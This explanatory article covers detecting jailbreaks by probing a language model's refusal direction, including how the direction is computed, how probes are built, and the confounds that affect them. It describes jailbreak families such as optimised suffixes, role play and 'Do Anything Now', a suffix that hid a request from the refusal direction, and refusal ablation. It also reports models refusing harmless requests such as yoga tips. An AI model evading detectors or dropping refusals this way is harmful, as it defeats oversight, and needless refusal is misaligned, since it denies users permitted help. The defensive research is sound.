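# Detecting jailbreaks by probing a language model's refusal direction

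## Refusals, jailbreaks and the activations inside a language model

Activation-based jailbreak detection guards a chat model by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, whereas most filters examine only the text. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model's safety training would otherwise make it refuse. In a model trained to refuse, harmful and harmless prompts produce measurably different activations. The difference between the average activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones gives a "refusal direction". A simple classifier, usually a linear probe or a support vector machine, can then score a new prompt before the model starts to answer.

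### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection, some of it unsafe. Nothing at that stage makes it decline harmful requests, which it learns to do in later training. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on ordinary instructions with good answers, plus a small share of harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals to train two mid-sized open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The models then resisted more than 90% of harmful test prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of prompts that only looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", where Python is a programming language.

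*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces these mistaken refusals to cues in the training examples. Harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to refuse in response to that wording too. A detector that relies on the model's reaction to a prompt could also mistake harmless prompts for harmful ones.

Commercial developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a reward score steers the model towards better answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed that reward. Its earlier model o3 had learned to either comply or refuse, depending on the intent it inferred from the prompt. When two prompts asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, o3 answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the blunter one. For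 GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so that a partial but safe answer can earn a high reward. A refusal direction depends on the split between refusing and complying, which is less clean in a model trained this way.

### What a jailbreak does

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as the transformation of a harmful request that the model would refuse into a different prompt. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer fulfils the original request. When the attacker leaves the request in place and surrounds it with other text, the result is a wrapped request.

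Four families of attack recur in work on detection. Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens, often gibberish to people, that a search program appends to a request and adjusts until the model is likely to comply. Role-play templates cast the model as a character exempt from the usual restrictions. In automated rewriting, a second language model rephrases the request, often over several rounds, using the target's replies as feedback. Persuasion attacks add arguments or appeals that might sway a person. Researchers divide attacks into families differently, and although Xu and colleagues and *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) each identify seven, their lists differ.

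Many attackers reuse jailbreak prompts that circulate online. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million real ChatGPT conversations in *WildChat* and found users pasting in such prompts. One well-known template, "Do Anything Now", appeared 2,337 times from 531 users, and an automatic toxicity filter flagged ChatGPT's answer in 16% of cases. For another template, it flagged 71%.

The variety of attacks is a problem for any filter that examines only the text. A program can detect an optimised suffix by measuring how improbable the text is, but a persuasive paraphrase reads like normal prose. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, give this as the reason for looking inside the model, where evidence of the intent may survive a change of wording. Whether it does has to be tested, and the result varies with the attack.

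### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The description here follows Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the work that gave the refusal direction its usual form. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of up to several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3 8B and 80 in Llama-3 70B. Each layer makes two additions to the vector xᵢ of the token at position i:

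```
x̃ᵢ      = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)
next xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)
```

The attention component brings in information from the token's own position and earlier ones. The MLP, a small neural network, works on each token separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The value of the residual stream for one token at one layer is a vector called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

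Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token's activation can contain information from the whole prompt.

In a chat model, the final prompt token is the last token of the chat template, a fixed frame that software puts around the user's message before the model processes it. The template has markers that open the user's turn, close it, and open the assistant's turn. The final token is the same whatever the user typed, so any difference between its activations on two prompts must come from the tokens before it.

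The model also computes the first word of its reply from this position. Arditi and colleagues used this to estimate how likely a refusal is without generating any text. Models tend to open their refusals with a few stock phrases ("I cannot", "I'm sorry"), so the researchers added up the probabilities of the tokens that begin those phrases. In Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, this sum separated harmful from harmless instructions.

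### Concepts as directions

An activation is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The classic example comes from word vectors, where the offset from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the offset from "man" to "woman", so one direction represents gender in both pairs.

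*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak version is supported by many cases, including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, but evidence that one feature is a direction does not show that any other feature is.

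The definition of the concept also matters. In one experiment described in the survey, researchers trained a model on records of Othello games, then tried to read the colour of each piece from the model's activations with a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries. The probe was right 62–75% of the time when it classified pieces as black or white, but 99% of the time when it classified them as "mine" or "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only if it specifies the model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. This applies at least as much to the concept "harmful" as to the pieces in Othello.

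Reading a direction takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose activations had just two entries and the direction of interest were (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by that length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results. With a unit vector, the dot product is the projection, the length of the activation along the direction:

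- for the activation (2, 1), 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2
- for the activation (5, 5), 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7
- for the activation (5, −1.25), 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × (−1.25) = 2

A threshold of 4 would flag the second activation and pass the other two. The first and third get the same score although they lie well apart, because a projection ignores any component at right angles to the direction. Some studies also divide the projection by the activation's length, which gives the cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on the angle between the activation and the direction. The arithmetic is the same for activations with thousands of entries. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a single activation of that size has sizeable projections onto many directions at once.

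### Reading activations compared with reading text

The common alternative to reading activations is a text guard, a separate model that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe from the text alone. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals. The company running the model has this access, but customers who use it over the internet normally don't. Anyone can read the activations of an open-weight model, because its parameters are public.

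A probe adds very little computation, because the model already produces its activations in order to answer and the probe only takes a weighted sum of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes the added computation as negligible. An earlier Anthropic system, which ran separate classifiers over the text, increased computation by 23%.

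A text guard can be used with different chat models, but a probe can't, because a direction found in one model's activations has no meaning in another's. A probe also depends on the model under attack. If a jailbreak changes that model's activations so that the request looks harmless there, the probe has nothing left to detect, though a separate guard might still catch it.

### Measuring a detector

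A detector assigns each prompt a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold from harmless prompts alone: to allow false alarms on 5% of them, they take the score that 95% of a harmless sample falls below. Suppose a detector with some such threshold gives these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
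| Harmless prompts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate, is 80/100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, but the fraction of alarms that are real attacks does. With 100,000 harmless prompts instead of 1,000, the same 5% rate would produce 5,000 false alarms alongside the 80 detected attacks.

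The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, with ties counted as one half. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) computes it this way. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks at a low false-positive rate. If five of 100 harmless prompts score above every attack and the other 95 score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.95. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts must set the threshold above four of those five, so the detector catches no attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found milder cases in real detectors, which had a high AUROC but a low detection rate for particular attack families. They recommend reporting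 each family's detection rate at a stated low false-positive rate.

Attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer, so it describes both the attack and the model it targets. A detector can flag an attack that would have failed anyway, so a detection rate of 80% does not mean the detector prevented 80% of harmful answers.

The rate also depends on which evaluator judges the answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under an optimised-suffix attack. A human annotator counted 4.2% of one model's answers and 5.0% of the other's as successes, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that changing how many tokens the model generates could shift the rate by up to 30% under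 older scoring methods. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same evaluator and settings.

### The prompt collections that recur

Five collections supply most of the prompts in this research.

- AdvBench has 520 harmful behaviours, mostly short and blunt instructions. Wan and colleagues found it to be the most reused dataset in the 76 papers they reviewed.
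- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours in seven subject areas, 110 of them involving images. Its 200 "standard" behaviours follow the pattern of AdvBench and similar sets.
- Alpaca has 52,002 instructions generated by a language model, nearly all harmless, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. It is a usual source of harmless examples.
- XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote by hand, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones ("What's the best way to gut a fish?") and 200 unsafe counterparts. Llama-2 70B with its original system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation, refused 38% of the safe ones outright.
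- WildChat is the collection of real ChatGPT conversations from Zhao and colleagues.

WildChat is the closest of the five to what a deployed detector would face, and it differs from Alpaca in ways that matter for false alarms. Its user messages average about 296 tokens, compared with about 20 in Alpaca, and nearly half are in languages other than English. At least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged about 10% of user turns, so an alarm on a WildChat prompt is not necessarily false.

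## How a refusal direction is computed from harmful and harmless prompts

Computing a refusal direction requires only two averages and a subtraction. It is harder to choose which prompts to compare, and at which token and layer, and to check that the resulting vector is related to refusal.

### Where the method came from

Arditi and colleagues' method combines ideas that several groups published in 2023. Andy Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, which studies and changes a model's behaviour through its activations, and used pairs of harmful and harmless inputs to find a representation of harmfulness. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used the difference in means on true and false statements, and Nora Belrose analysed why this technique works well. Nina Panickssery first suggested looking for a linear refusal direction. Panickssery and others computed a vector from multiple-choice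 questions. It changed refusals on such questions, but not in longer answers.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found one vector for each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and showed that changing a model's activations along its vector changed whether its full written answers were refusals. They called the result an existence proof and wrote that their extraction method was probably not the best one.

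Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later applied this method to prompts in 14 languages (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*). Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) applied it to small models that shared their data and differed only in their training runs (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*). Researchers have disputed whether a single direction captures refusal, and whether refusing and recognising harm have separate directions.

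### From prompts to a grid of vectors

Arditi and colleagues drew 128 harmful training prompts at random from the AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023 datasets, and took 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. For validation they set aside 32 more prompts of each kind, the harmful ones from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. No instruction appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

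They put each prompt into the model's chat template and recorded activations at every template token that follows the user's instruction, not only at the final one. Write xᵢˡ(t) for the activation at token position i and layer l when the model processes prompt t. The two means and their difference are then:

```
μᵢˡ = (1/128) × Σ xᵢˡ(t)    over the harmful training prompts
νᵢˡ = (1/128) × Σ xᵢˡ(t)    over the harmless training prompts
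rᵢˡ = μᵢˡ − νᵢˡ
```

Each combination of token position and layer gives one candidate vector r. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, so there are 32 × 5 = 160 candidates.

The length of a candidate vector is the distance between the two means. This length matters when researchers add the vector to a model's activations, but not when they project activations onto it, because a projection uses only the vector's direction.

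### A worked example

Suppose activations had two entries, and three prompts of each kind gave these values at one token and layer:

| | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | (4, 1), (5, 2), (6, 0) | (5, 1) |
| Harmless prompts | (1, 1), (0, 2), (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

The difference in means is (5, 1) − (1, 1) = (4, 0). Its length is 4, so the unit vector is (1, 0), and the projection of any activation onto it is the activation's first entry. The harmful prompts have projections of 4, 5 and 6, and the harmless ones have projections of 1, 0 and 2.

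A detector can use a threshold halfway between the projected means, at (5 + 1)/2 = 3, which puts all six prompts on the correct side. The second entry varies just as much within each set, but its mean is 1 in both, so the difference between the means is 0 in that entry.

Adding the full vector (4, 0) to the harmless mean (1, 1) gives the harmful mean, (5, 1). Keeping the vector's length is useful because adding the vector once then moves an average harmless activation to the harmful mean.

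### Choosing a vector by its effect on behaviour

A grid of 160 candidates needs a rule for picking one, and Arditi and colleagues based theirs on how each candidate changes refusals. Their measure was P, the total probability of the tokens that typically open a refusal, converted to log-odds:

```
refusal score = log( P / (1 − P) )
```

A score of 0 means the model is as likely to refuse as not. A refusal probability of 0.9 gives a score of about 2.2, and 0.1 gives about −2.2. The score was also used to clean the validation and test sets by dropping harmful prompts the model was likely to answer and harmless ones it was likely to refuse.

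A candidate had to meet three conditions:

- Adding it had to raise the average refusal score on harmless validation prompts above 0.
- Removing it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged. The limit was an average of 0.1 in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers. Near the output, a vector may do no more than make a particular word likely, such as the "I" that opens "I cannot".

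Among the candidate directions that met all three criteria, the researchers chose the one whose removal lowered the refusal score on harmful prompts the most. The whole selection took about an hour for the largest models.

The chosen place varied by model. The table's last column gives the average refusal score on harmless validation prompts with the vector added.

| Model | Chosen layer | Template token | Score with vector added |
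|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | second to last | 6.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | fifth to last | 7.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | last | 1.1 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | last | 5.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | fifth to last | 0.1 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | last | 1.9 |

Nine of the 13 vectors came from the final prompt token. In Llama-3 8B and 70B, the best position was the marker that closes the user's turn, right after the instruction.

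Sometimes no candidate vector meets the conditions. Chang and colleagues applied them to twelve models with one billion parameters. Each model had 112 candidates, one for each combination of its 16 layers and seven template tokens. In five models no candidate passed, and the researchers had to drop the limit on KL divergence. No combination of layer and token passed in all twelve models, and the most successful one passed in five.

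Some researchers choose the token position and layers in advance instead of searching over them. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, averaged activations from 450 AdvBench and 450 Alpaca prompts at the final prompt token only, and took vectors at three layers set by the model's depth. Before relying on a vector, they checked that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, because the effect depended on the layer.

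### The causal evidence

The main test used prompts that had played no part in the selection. Arditi and colleagues added the vector r to the activations at the layer it came from, for every token, while each model answered 100 harmless Alpaca instructions:

```
new x = x + r
```

Adding the vector made the models refuse even innocuous requests, which they rarely did otherwise. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the vector stopped most refusals of harmful requests across the 13 models.

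Because removing the vector also worked, it is less likely to be just one of many ways to push a model into refusing, and the addition result makes it less likely that the vector is a general ingredient of coherent answers. The strength of the effect differs between models. In Llama-3 70B, adding the chosen vector brought the average refusal score on harmless validation prompts to only 0.1, slightly above even odds of refusing.

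Chang and colleagues found that the effect is gradual. They added increasing amounts of the vector to one of their models while it answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts. An automatic judge counted 48% of the answers as non-refusals when nothing was added. That figure fell with every increase, reaching 21% at the largest. The judge missed many refusals, so both percentages are too high, but the steady decline is hard to explain unless the vector influences whether the model refuses.

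None of this establishes what the vector represents. Arditi and colleagues named it the "refusal direction" for what it does, and noted that it might represent "harm", "danger", or something with no simple name.

### Choosing a vector by how well it sorts prompts

To choose a direction for a detector, one can skip the interventions, project activations from held-out prompts onto each candidate vector, and keep the vector that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. This takes less compute and directly measures the separation a detector relies on.

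A vector that separates harmful from harmless prompts doesn't necessarily play a causal role in refusal, because the prompts differ in many ways at once. Even a vector that separates them perfectly might track their subject, length or punctuation, and that information might not affect whether the model refuses. When a researcher adds the vector to the model's activations, the prompt stays the same and only the activations change, so any change in the answer comes from the intervention. Comparison with a random vector of the same size can rule out the possibility that any disturbance that large would have had the same effect.

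The direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts may not be the one that best steers the model. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested several directions for Gemma 2B on 400 prompts, half of them harmful, from the safety dataset WildGuard. They measured how accurately each direction sorted the prompts and how well it steered the model. For steering, they used a ratio that compares the likelihood of the model's proper opening (a refusal for a harmful prompt, compliance for a harmless one) with that of the opposite opening after an intervention. A lower ratio means a stronger effect.

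The vector from Arditi and colleagues steered the model strongly, with a ratio of 0.016, but sorted only 50.0% of the prompts correctly. A direction fitted by logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, sorted 65.7% correctly but had a much weaker effect on the model, with a ratio of 0.35. An accuracy of exactly 50% on a balanced set may mean that the threshold was in the wrong place and every prompt landed on one side. The projections could then still contain useful information that a detector with that threshold would miss.

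Results from Chang and colleagues support the same conclusion. They compared pairs of models to test whether the one with the larger projection on a jailbreak prompt was also more likely to refuse it. The correlation was 0.31 at the layer and token that most often passed the selection conditions, and 0.58 at a later layer, which the 80% rule excludes.

Another reason a vector chosen for its effect on refusals might make a poor jailbreak detector is that a successful jailbreak prevents the refusal. Arditi and colleagues appended one optimised suffix to 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B normally refused. The suffix reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, whereas random suffixes of the same length left it high. A detector using that direction would have missed the attack. The experiment tested only one suffix on one small model,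 but the concern applies to any vector that follows the model's decision more closely than the content of the request.

### How differences between the prompt sets enter the vector

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common and keeps every average difference between them. A simple model makes this precise. Suppose an activation is the sum of a constant b, a vector u that is present when the prompt is harmful, a vector v that is present when it uses role play, and random noise:

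```
x = b + h·u + s·v + noise
```

Here h is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and s is 1 for role play and 0 otherwise. Let p be the share of harmful prompts that use role play and q the share of harmless prompts that do. The noise averages out and b cancels, which leaves:

```
r = u + (p − q)·v
```

Suppose harmful content adds a vector u to a prompt's activations and role play adds a vector v. If role play is equally common in both sets, the difference in means is u. If 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones use role play, the difference is u + 0.9v, which includes most of the effect of role play as well as the effect of harm. Collecting more prompts in the same proportions reduces the noise but does not remove the 0.9v.

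In the worked example, suppose role play raises the second entry by 6 and all three harmful prompts use it. Their activations become (4, 7), (5, 8) and (6, 6), with a mean of (5, 7), and the direction becomes (4, 6). If an activation's score is its dot product with this direction, the midpoint threshold is 36. A harmless role-play prompt at (1, 7) then scores 46 and is wrongly flagged, while a plainly worded harmful request at (5, 2) scores 32 and is missed.

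Besides harmfulness, the most obvious difference between the harmful and harmless prompts in the standard sets is topic. The harmful examples that Arditi and colleagues print are about creating phishing scams, writing computer viruses and breaking into buildings, while the harmless ones are about grammar, sleep and going to college. A vector computed from such sets may partly represent crime as a subject, in which case a question about how to recognise phishing would also score high. The vector can also partly represent prompt length, for example when someone contrasts long wrapped requests with Alpaca's short instructions.

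The format of the prompts can matter just as much. Chang and colleagues computed a second direction, meant to represent harm, from activations at the last token of each instruction. They noticed that 84% of their harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of their harmless ones; the rest ended in something else, such as punctuation. In 71 of 75 models, the identity of that last token explained 97–99% of the variation in projections onto the direction, which therefore mostly reflected how the text ended.

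Using the shared template tokens after the instruction reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. At the final prompt token, the instruction's last token still explained 19–57% of the variation in projections onto the refusal direction. A separate test is needed to tell whether a trained classifier learns such surface cues.

### Building better-matched sets

Given this formula, one remedy is to make the two sets of prompts alike in everything except harm. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a benign request on the same theme, so a model that treats the two halves differently is responding to harm and not merely to the subject. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) used JailbreakBench to study refusals for this reason. The paired requests can still differ in length and punctuation, so a designer would have to check those as well.

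Zhang and colleagues also matched the format of the benign requests to that of the attacks. Many attacks encode a request, for instance by replacing letters with look-alike characters, and put it inside a template with instructions for handling the text. They encoded the benign requests and put them in templates in the same way, and added a version with the template but no encoding to separate the effects of the two. Their experiment measured refusal rates, not activations, but the same design would suit a contrast set for a detector, because comparing encoded harmful prompts with ordinary harmless ones would yield a vector that largely represents encoding.

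Researchers can sort prompts by whether they are harmful or by whether the model refuses them, and the choice matters more when the prompts are encoded. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the benign ones, so the two methods produce similar sets. When the requests were written with look-alike characters, the model refused 99% of both kinds, so sorting by response would put nearly every benign request in the "refused" set.

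Many researchers avoid choosing between harm and refusal as the label by using prompts on which the two agree. Wang and colleagues dropped harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse before they computed the means. This gives a cleaner signal, but the harmful and harmless sets then differ in both harmfulness and refusal, and subtracting the means doesn't separate the two. The selection also leaves out harmful requests that the model answers, which are the cases a jailbreak detector is meant to catch.

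### Keeping test prompts out of the contrast sets

Many collections share or copy prompts, so a detector's test set can easily contain prompts used to compute its refusal direction. Chang and colleagues compared 720 harmful instructions with their test prompts, which came from seven public sources, and removed 143 of the instructions, about one in five. They removed only 10 of the 18,793 harmless instructions in the training pool.

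The researchers split texts into runs of eight consecutive tokens. They removed an instruction if the runs it shared with a test prompt covered more than half of either text, or if the two were identical. Checking both texts is important for jailbreaks because a short harmful instruction in a long role-play prompt makes up only a small part of that prompt, so a check based on the longer text alone would miss it. They also stopped using HarmBench for validation because it was one of their test sources.

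The size of the sets matters much less. Chang and colleagues used 256 prompts of each kind, split them at random into halves of 128, and computed a direction from each half. Projections onto the two directions agreed almost perfectly, with an estimated reliability between 0.993 and 0.999. The original 128 prompts per set are therefore enough to compute a stable direction, but that direction can still include everything that distinguishes AdvBench from Alpaca.

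That stability holds only within one model and closely related models. When two models came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the order of their later training examples, their refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.95. When the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the average was −0.02, so the directions were nearly perpendicular. A developer who retrains a model from scratch therefore has to compute the direction again, even if the data and method are the same.

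### Prompts in other languages

Translating a prompt changes its wording but keeps its meaning, so it is a way to test what the vector represents. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the original method's English prompts into 13 other languages. For each language, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts and identified the words models use to begin a refusal.

The resulting directions were roughly parallel across languages and had similar effects. Adding the English vector to Gemma-2 9B cut its compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages, and vectors from German and Thai prompts did about as well. These languages have different scripts and little shared vocabulary, so the vector can't depend only on particular English words.

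Yoruba was the exception. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba but 2% in English. In Gemma-2 9B, adding the English vector lowered compliance with Yoruba requests only from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the direction transfers between languages in which the model has learned to refuse.

Parallel directions may not be equally good for detection. The researchers used the silhouette score to measure how well the harmful and harmless activations formed separate groups. The score approaches 1 when each point lies much closer to its own group than to the other, and a higher score is better for a detector.

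| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

In Llama and Qwen, the harmful and harmless groups overlapped far more outside English, and the harmful prompts that the model answered lay between them. A threshold set on English prompts could therefore let through many harmful requests in German or Thai, even though the direction is right. Some of the similarity between the directions may come from differences in topic between AdvBench and Alpaca, which were the same in every language because the prompts were translations.

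### Prompts in another style or from another dataset

Karlekar and colleagues tested the confound between harm and style using WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts. Some prompts are direct requests, and others are "adversarial", meaning they use role play, hypothetical scenarios or disguised wording. In the training data, 95% of the harmful prompts were adversarial and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. They tested each direction on data with the same link between harm and style, with no link, and with the link reversed.

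A detector that responded only to style would be right 95% of the time on the first test, 50% on the second and 5% on the third, whereas one that responded only to harm would do equally well on all three. For Gemma 2B, the difference in means scored 94.7%, 69.3% and 44.0%. Logistic regression did hardly better, at 94.5%, 70.8% and 46.5%. Both directions evidently encoded a good deal of style, which was not apparent from their accuracy on the first test.

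The researchers give two reasons why a direction may fail in a new setting. It may reflect a feature that merely accompanied harm in the training data, as in the formula above. Or the model may represent harm differently in direct and adversarial prompts, in which case no single direction fits both, even if the prompt sets are well balanced.

Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), tries to handle both. It learns one direction w₀ that all styles share, plus a correction w_z for each style z, at right angles to w₀:

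```
score = w₀·x + w_z·x + b
```

A detector that doesn't know a prompt's style can use w₀ alone. The table gives the percentage of prompts sorted correctly.

| Model and layer | Direction | Same link as in training | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, layer 10 | difference in means | 94.7 | 44.0 |
| | logistic regression | 94.5 | 46.5 |
| | CARE, shared part | 91.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 10 | difference in means | 95.3 | 24.0 |
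| | logistic regression | 94.6 | 33.6 |
| | CARE, shared part | 95.9 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 15 | difference in means | 94.0 | 22.7 |
| | logistic regression | 94.1 | 37.2 |
| | CARE, shared part | 93.6 | 51.5 |

The shared direction worked well in Gemma. In Qwen it beat the simpler directions but was no better than guessing once the link between harm and style was reversed. Adding the style-specific correction didn't help in Qwen, and in Gemma it reduced accuracy on the reversed test from 81.5% to 43.4%. A link as strong as the 95% used here can occur in practice, since contrasting jailbreak prompts with plain Alpaca instructions creates a 100% link.

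CARE needs training prompts labeled by style, with enough examples of the rarer combinations, such as harmless role play. For Gemma 2B, its shared direction correctly classified 79.7% of prompts from WildGuard, a dataset that none of the directions had been fitted to, compared with 65.2% for the difference in means.

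## How linear probes and support vector machines flag a jailbreak

A refusal direction becomes a detector when someone sets a threshold on the activation's projection onto it. More elaborate detectors use more of the activation, so they can catch attacks that a single projection misses, but they also depend more on their training prompts.

### A threshold on the projection

Write r̂ for the refusal direction scaled to length 1, x for the prompt's activation and τ for the threshold. The rule is:

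```
flag the prompt if  r̂·x > τ
```

In the toy example, the direction was (1, 0), so the detector compared only an activation's first entry with the threshold of 3. Suppose an attacker wraps two harmful requests in role play, which lowers the first entry and raises the second. The activations are now (2.5, 4) and (2, 5). Their projections, 2.5 and 2, are below the threshold, so the detector misses both requests.

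Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the harmless prompt at (2, 0) also has a projection of 2. The wrapped requests differ from the harmless prompts only in the second entry, which doesn't affect the projection.

### Logistic regression on the whole activation

Logistic regression gives every entry of the activation its own weight, adds a constant b, and converts the resulting score into a number between 0 and 1:

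```
score = w·x + b
p     = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))
```

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, so flagging prompts with p above 0.5 is the same as comparing w·x with a threshold of −b. Training searches for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss, where y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one:

```
loss = −(1/N) × Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]
```

The loss is largest for confident mistakes. The projection detector corresponds to weights (1, 0) and b = −3, so the wrapped request at (2, 5) scores −1, which gives p = 0.27 and a loss of −log 0.27, or about 1.3. If p rose to 0.82, the loss would fall to 0.2. Training can raise p this much by putting some weight on the second entry.

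Weights of (1, 1) with a threshold of 4 catch both wrapped requests and pass the three plain harmless prompts. But a harmless role-play prompt at (1, 4) scores 5, so the detector wrongly flags it. If the developer adds that prompt to the training data, weights of (2, 1) with a threshold of 7.5 sort every point correctly:

| Prompt | Activation | Weights (1, 0), threshold 3 | Weights (1, 1), threshold 4 | Weights (2, 1), threshold 7.5 |
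|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | (4, 1) | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Plain harmful | (5, 2) | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Plain harmful | (6, 0) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Wrapped harmful | (2.5, 4) | 2.5, missed | 6.5 | 9 |
| Wrapped harmful | (2, 5) | 2, missed | 7 | 9 |
| Plain harmless | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Plain harmless | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain harmless | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmless role play | (1, 4) | 1 | 5, false alarm | 6 |

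The last two columns come from the same kind of classifier and differ only by one extra training example, a harmless prompt in the style of the attacks.

The difference in means depends only on the two averages, whereas logistic regression uses every training activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression can therefore find a better separating direction when the line between the averages is not the best one. For example, activations may vary widely along that line for reasons unrelated to harm, and training can then shift weight to entries that vary less.

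A linear probe can easily overfit its training prompts. An activation in Llama-3 8B has 4,096 entries, so the probe has 4,096 weights. With 256 training prompts, it can almost always sort the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that the probe can detect jailbreaks. Developers add a penalty on large weights, which makes the probe less likely to depend on small quirks of the data, and measure accuracy on prompts that weren't used in training.

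*When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026), which trains a probe to detect jailbreaks of language models that control physical actions, gives a typical recipe:

1. Rescale each entry of the activation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training prompts.
2. Split the training set into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and rotate until each part has served as the test.
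3. Repeat this at every layer and keep the layer with the highest average accuracy.
4. Flag new prompts with p of at least 0.5.

The accuracy from step 3 is biased slightly upward for the chosen layer, because the same data was used to select the layer and measure its accuracy. A probe can also use more than one layer. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector and trained a linear probe on it.

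### A linear support vector machine

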